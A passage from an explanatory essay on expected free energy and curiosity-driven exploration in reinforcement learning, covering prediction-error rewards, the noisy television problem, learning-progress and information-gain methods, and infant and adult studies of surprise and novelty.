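| Variational free energy | The negative of the evidence lower bound, in machine learning |
| Salience | Expected information gain about hidden states |
| Novelty | Expected information gain about parameters |
| Instrumental, pragmatic or extrinsic value | Expected utility, where utility is the logarithm of the preference probability |

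According to *Sophisticated Inference*, expected free energy reduces to Lindley's experimental design when the preferences are removed, and to expected utility when the information terms are removed. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) accordingly presents expected free energy as a fairly universal objective, with older methods as special cases.

Active inference mainly adds a way to combine rewards and information. Gautheron and colleagues point out that any reward *r* can become a preference distribution proportional to *e*^*r*, which puts both in the same units. This is useful for penalties as well as goals. In one simulation, they penalised questions that people often took more than 20 seconds to answer. This saved about 0.6 seconds per question, but the uncertainty was as large as the saving.

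Measuring preferences and information in the same units doesn't determine how much information is worth relative to reward. Doubling every reward gives a different preference distribution, and nothing in the theory favours one over the other. This choice determines whether the agent whose first press of A failed gets stuck on B. With a preference of 0.8 for light, it switches to B permanently. With a preference of 0.6, it tries A again, because pressing A scores only 0.11 bits worse than B on preference and gains 0.18 bits of information.

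Gautheron and colleagues describe the combined score as a heuristic for agents that can't plan far ahead, and accept that full planning would generally do better. A full planner values information by how much it improves later choices, whereas expected free energy assigns value to information even when no choices remain. If the agent with the 0.6 preference had only one press left, it would still press A to learn something it could never use, even though it expected a 32% chance of light from A and 50% from B.

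## Whether prediction error drives useful exploration in machines and people

An active inference agent works out in advance what each action could teach it. Many machine-learning systems use a simpler rule that treats the size of a prediction error as a reward, so the agent goes wherever its predictions are worst. Researchers have tested this rule on simulated agents, and psychologists have studied whether infants and adults also explore more after a failed prediction.

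### Rewarding an agent for its errors

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. This is slow when rewards are rare. An agent in a maze, for example, may receive nothing until it happens to reach the exit. Designers can add a second reward that the agent generates itself:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{int}}$$

Here *r*^ext comes from the environment, *r*^int is the *intrinsic reward*, and β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using the agent's own prediction error, a design that Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write as

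$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

where *ŝ* is the state the agent predicted and *s* is the state it observed. The agent seeks out situations it predicts badly and learns from them. Its errors there shrink, the reward falls, and it moves on.

This works only if the errors shrink. An agent can never predict the next frame of a television showing static, so it keeps being rewarded for watching and stays in front of the screen. Researchers call this the *noisy television problem*. It also arises with the box. Suppose the agent has learned the true chances, 0.8 for button A and 0.1 for button B. Its average surprise is then 0.72 bits per press of A and 0.47 per press of B. An agent rewarded for surprise would keep pressing A, although it has nothing left to learn from either button. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Computational mechanisms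 of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* that an agent can learn from a gamble with an unknown chance of winning, but not from one it knows to be 50–50.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that an intrinsic reward that never fades may also pull the agent permanently away from the best behaviour for its main task. It recommends intrinsic rewards that fall to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

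Rewarding raw error can lead an agent to evidence that a search for information gain would miss. Suppose the agent still considers only worlds 1 and 2, with odds of 64 to 1 on world 1. Pressing A brings an average surprise of 0.72 bits and pressing B brings 1 bit, so an agent rewarded for surprise presses B and collects evidence that its worlds are wrong about B. An agent seeking information gain would never press B. But the error-seeking agent finds this evidence by luck. If the box had a third button that really did work half the time, pressing it would also bring an average surprise of 1 bit, and the agent would have no reason to prefer B.

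### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber made a second proposal in 1991, which was to reward the agent for improving. Its simplest version compares the error on an observation before and after the agent learns from it:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = e(\theta_t) - e(\theta_{t+1})$$

Here *e* is the error, θ is the agent's model, and θ_{t+1} is the model after the update. This measures *learning progress*. Static should produce little reward, because the model can't get better at predicting it.

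In practice, the agent can get some reward from noise. Learning from an observation moves the forecast towards what just happened, so the error on that observation falls even if the next one will be unrelated. Suppose an agent uses Laplace's rule to predict whether a button will light a lamp, which it does half the time, and has seen five lights in ten presses. It gives the next light a probability of 6/12. If the lamp lights, that probability rises to 7/13, and the surprise of the light it has just seen falls by 0.107 bits. A failure would bring the same reward, although neither result teaches the agent much.

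Bhaskara and Wang compared several rewards for agents in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent predicted the fixed patterns.

| What the agent sought | Average error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Large prediction errors | 7.11 |
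| Cells it had rarely visited | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Errors above a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Errors above the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent that sought large errors spent almost all its time among the random patterns and learned almost nothing about the fixed ones. The agent that sought learning progress did much better, but still worse than one that moved at random. Random movement works well here because the grid has no walls, so a wandering agent soon reaches the half with the fixed patterns.

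Bhaskara and Wang's own method did best among those that an agent could use without being told the noise level. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain at each cell once the model has learned all it can. The reward is

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = e(\theta_t) - \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

where φ is the critic's estimate for the current state and action. The critic only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict, which is easier than learning its pattern. By step 400 its estimates for the random cells were within 5% of the correct value, so the agent could turn to the learnable cells long before its model was accurate.

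*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measures an agent's progress by comparing its current model with the previous version. The agent updates its model at intervals, and a second network estimates the error the previous version would have made on a new observation. The reward is that estimate minus the current model's error on the same observation. The current model has not yet trained on that observation, so the agent gets no reward for memorising a noisy frame.

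Hou and colleagues tested their method in a simulated car task where one action replaced the agent's view with random numbers. Without this distraction, their agent visited 77% of the possible combinations of position and speed, fewer than several rivals. With it, their agent visited 67%, the most of any method, while a method based on prediction error fell from 91% to 13%. A method that resists noise may therefore explore less in a quiet environment. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their reward is never smaller than a fixed multiple of the information gained. This still allows a large reward to accompany a small gain, so it does not guarantee their claim that the two rise together.

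### Estimating what an observation will teach

The rewards above score an observation after the agent has made it. Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, score an action beforehand. For each possible result, the agent imagines how its forecast would change, and then averages the changes:

$$\text{PIG}(a, s) = \sum_{s^*} \hat p(s^*)\; \text{KL}\left(\hat p_{\text{after } s^*} \,\|\, \hat p\right)$$

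PIG stands for *predicted information gain*, *p̂* is the current forecast for action *a* in state *s*, and *s** is a possible result. Little and Sommer prove that, if the agent's starting beliefs are right, PIG equals the expected improvement in its forecasts. For the button that works half the time, PIG is 0.082 bits before the first press and 0.004 bits after ten presses in which the light came on five times. One-step learning progress was 25 times as large at that point.

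In Little and Sommer's simulated maze of 36 rooms, an agent that always took the action with the highest predicted information gain (PIG) learned no faster than one that moved at random, because the most informative rooms were often several moves away. An agent that planned ahead using PIG learned faster than earlier strategies in all three types of environment tested. Little and Sommer gave their agents starting beliefs that matched how the environments were generated, so the tests do not show how PIG performs when the agent's set of possible worlds is wrong.

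Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019), in *World Discovery Models*, use neural networks to estimate how much an observation helps with later predictions. Their agent predicts what it will see *H* steps later, once without its latest observation and once with it:

$$r^{\text{int}} = L\left(o_{t+H},\, \hat p_{\text{without } o_t}\right) - L\left(o_{t+H},\, \hat p_{\text{with } o_t}\right)$$

*L* is the surprise of what the agent eventually sees. One frame of static doesn't help predict a later one, so both terms are large and their difference is close to zero.

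In one test, one room contained an object that jumped at random, and another contained an object that stayed still but started each 400-step episode in a new place. An agent that sought prediction errors watched the jumping object for an average of 158 steps and the still one for 0.1. With *H* set to 4, the new agent watched the jumping object for 1.4 steps and the still one for 300.

The choice of *H* matters because some noise is partly predictable. Azar and colleagues tested agents with an object that wandered one cell at a time, so its present position helped to predict its next one. Agents with *H* set to 1 or 2 watched it for more than 350 of the 400 steps, while the agent with *H* set to 4 ignored it. But longer horizons did worse in a maze with six rooms, where the agents that looked one or two steps ahead reached the last room and those that looked five or ten steps ahead did not.

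### What the repairs leave out

All these repairs make noise less attractive, but each also treats error that the agent's model cannot reduce as if it were noise. For example, the agent with only worlds 1 and 2 always forecasts one half for B, so it makes no learning progress on B and its predicted information gain is zero. A critic would learn that each press of B brings 1 bit of surprise whatever the agent does, and would subtract all of it. The agent would therefore ignore B for the same reason that it ignores static.

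Bhaskara and Wang regard this as an advantage, because an agent with limited capacity should spend its time on errors that its current model can reduce. That makes sense if the agent has to keep that model, but an agent that can add worlds needs to notice errors that only a different model could reduce. The evidence ratio does distinguish these errors from noise. A flexible neural network would have less trouble with B than two fixed worlds do, but it can have the same problem wherever it lacks an input or memory it needs.

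The noisy television problem is still not fully solved, and Hou and colleagues called it open in 2025. Their method had the highest score in four of six tests on Atari games, and in one hard game it began to score after 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for an established method. Bhaskara and Wang's 2026 results come only from the small grid, and their comparison does not include Hou and colleagues' method. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of AI systems focus too much on final performance. They propose using games with hidden or changing rules to measure how efficiently a system builds and revises its model as it explores.

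### Infants and impossible events

Infants look longer at events that adults would call impossible. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested 110 infants aged 11 months to see whether such events also change what infants learn and explore.

In one experiment, infants watched a toy roll down a ramp and behind a screen, where a wall blocked its path. When the experimenters removed the screen, some infants saw the toy resting against the wall, and others saw it on the far side, as if it had passed through. Each infant then had one minute to play with that toy and a new one. Infants who had seen the toy stopped by the wall divided their time about equally between the two, while those who had seen it on the far side preferred it to the new toy.

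Other infants saw a toy pushed along a surface, or pushed off its edge without falling. They also preferred the toy that had behaved impossibly. Infants tended to bang a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float, but they did not treat the new toy this way.

Stahl and Feigenson also found that infants learned what sound a toy made only after the toy had done something impossible. Seeing the impossible event did not help them learn the sound of a different toy, which suggests that the event had not simply made them more alert.

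These actions look like experiments, but the infants might only have been trying to make the event happen again. *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022) tested whether infants wanted an explanation. The first experiment repeated the wall experiment with 46 infants. Out of 30 seconds, those who had seen the impossible event spent 3.8 seconds longer with the familiar toy than with the new one, compared with 0.1 seconds longer for the others. In two further experiments, each with 20 infants, the experimenter then turned the wall round to reveal a large hole, and the preference for the familiar toy disappeared.

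The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation between infants that a comparison accounts for, excluding variation explained by the other factors.

| Comparison | Infants | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a toy's sound, after a possible or an impossible event | 40 | 0.23 |
| Exploring the toy, after a possible or an impossible event | 40 | 0.14 |
| Banging or dropping it, depending on the event | 40 | 0.21 |
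| Exploring the toy, repeated in 2022 | 46 | 0.11 |
| Exploring the toy, after seeing a solid wall or a hole | 44 | 0.13 |
| The same, with a new group who saw the hole | 44 | 0.09 |

The similar effects on exploration in 2015 and 2022 are encouraging, but the groups were small and both studies came from Feigenson's laboratory. The evidence about the hole is weaker because the last result was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the two comparisons were not fully independent, since both used the same 24 infants who had seen a solid wall. That evidence gets some support from the finding that infants who looked longer at the hole were also more likely to choose the new toy, with no such pattern for the solid wall.

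Perez and Feigenson also describe a 2017 study by Sim and Xu, in which an experimenter appeared to draw balls at random from two boxes of mixed colours. Thirteen-month-old infants spent more time reaching into a box that had produced balls of only one colour. Such a draw is improbable but possible, so infants do not need an inexplicable observation before they explore. The Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning* lists later work extending the effect of surprise on learning to events that violate social expectations.

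*Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that psychologists still disagree about whether infants look longer because they are surprised or simply because two scenes differ visually. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (Michel, Langeloh and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study of 21 infants, found no clear sign that pupils respond in the same way to four kinds of unexpected events. This is a reason for caution about using pupil size to measure surprise, but the study didn't test whether infants explore more after such events.

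### Adults who stop searching early

Thiel and Holm (2024), in *Conflict drives information seeking*, asked 281 people to predict where an animated fly was hiding. The first ten trials gave participants a strong expectation about how the task worked. Thiel and Holm then introduced random changes and new content to vary how often that expectation failed.

In a study by Thiel and Holm, failed predictions led people to seek information, and they came up with new explanations and estimated how likely each was. But their existing model limited what they considered. Many investigated only part of the problem and settled on a poor strategy, especially if what they were already doing brought some reward. Others understood the task correctly but failed to find or use the best strategy. The published study is a short summary without effect sizes, so it doesn't show how strong these tendencies were.

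The link with reward fits the example of the tribe, which had no pressing reason to test a ritual that seemed to work. Similarly, someone who gets a light from A 80% of the time may notice that B behaves oddly but not investigate, which is reasonable if nobody needs B.

### Surprise and novelty

Unexpected things are often also new, which makes it hard to tell which property people respond to. If button B produced a light on the thirteenth press, it would surprise someone who had come to expect failure, even though the button was already familiar to them. A button they had never pressed would be new to them whether or not its effect surprised them.

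Modirshanechi (2024), in *Seeking the new, learning from the unexpected*, separates surprise from novelty with a reinforcement learning model of people's choices. Participants searched for rare rewards by making sequences of choices that moved them between states, in an environment whose rules could change. In the model, surprise controls how fast a person learns, so an unexpected result makes them revise their beliefs more. Novelty determines where they explore. Modirshanechi compared the model with alternatives, using participants' choices and recordings of their brain activity, and found that the model needed both surprise and novelty to explain their behaviour.

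A second task added states with random outcomes, where seeking novelty is a poor strategy. Modirshanechi simulated agents that sought novelty, information gain or surprise under different definitions, then fitted the rival models to people's behaviour. Seeking novelty was still the most probable explanation. People also remained attracted to the random part of the environment, much as the agents were to the noisy television. Because this comparison can only identify the best of the models tested, Modirshanechi also checked whether data simulated from the fitted model resembled people's behaviour.

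This is important evidence against the idea that people simply go where their predictions fail, but it does not show that novelty always decides where they explore. Infants who had seen an impossible event chose the familiar toy over a new one. The situations are very different, though, since the infants chose between two toys just after a single striking event, while the adults searched for rewards over many steps. A 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, cited by Hou and colleagues, found that people also monitor their own learning progress as they explore. People may use several signals and rely on whichever suits the task.

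### When to search and where

The human studies support prediction error as a trigger for exploration. Infants explored more after an impossible event, and adults sought information when their predictions about the fly failed. But the size of the error cannot be the only trigger, because infants who watched the same impossible event stopped favouring the toy once they saw the hole that explained it. A machine that searches after every large error doesn't check whether it already has an explanation, which helps to explain why the surprise trigger in Li and colleagues' game did worse than never responding at all.

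Prediction error is much less reliable as a target for exploration. Simulated agents that sought it went to the noisiest part of the grid, and it did not explain where Modirshanechi's participants went. The infants' behavior with the toys suggests a better use for it. If they were testing explanations, they chose an action to suit the expectation that had failed, and the size of the error alone would not have been enough to decide whether to bang the toy or drop it.

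The explanation may also be somewhere other than where the error occurred. The infants could handle only the toys, but the explanation was a hole in the wall, which they could not have found by banging a toy car. Likewise, if B needs a minute between presses, the agent will find the cause only by leaving the button alone for that long.
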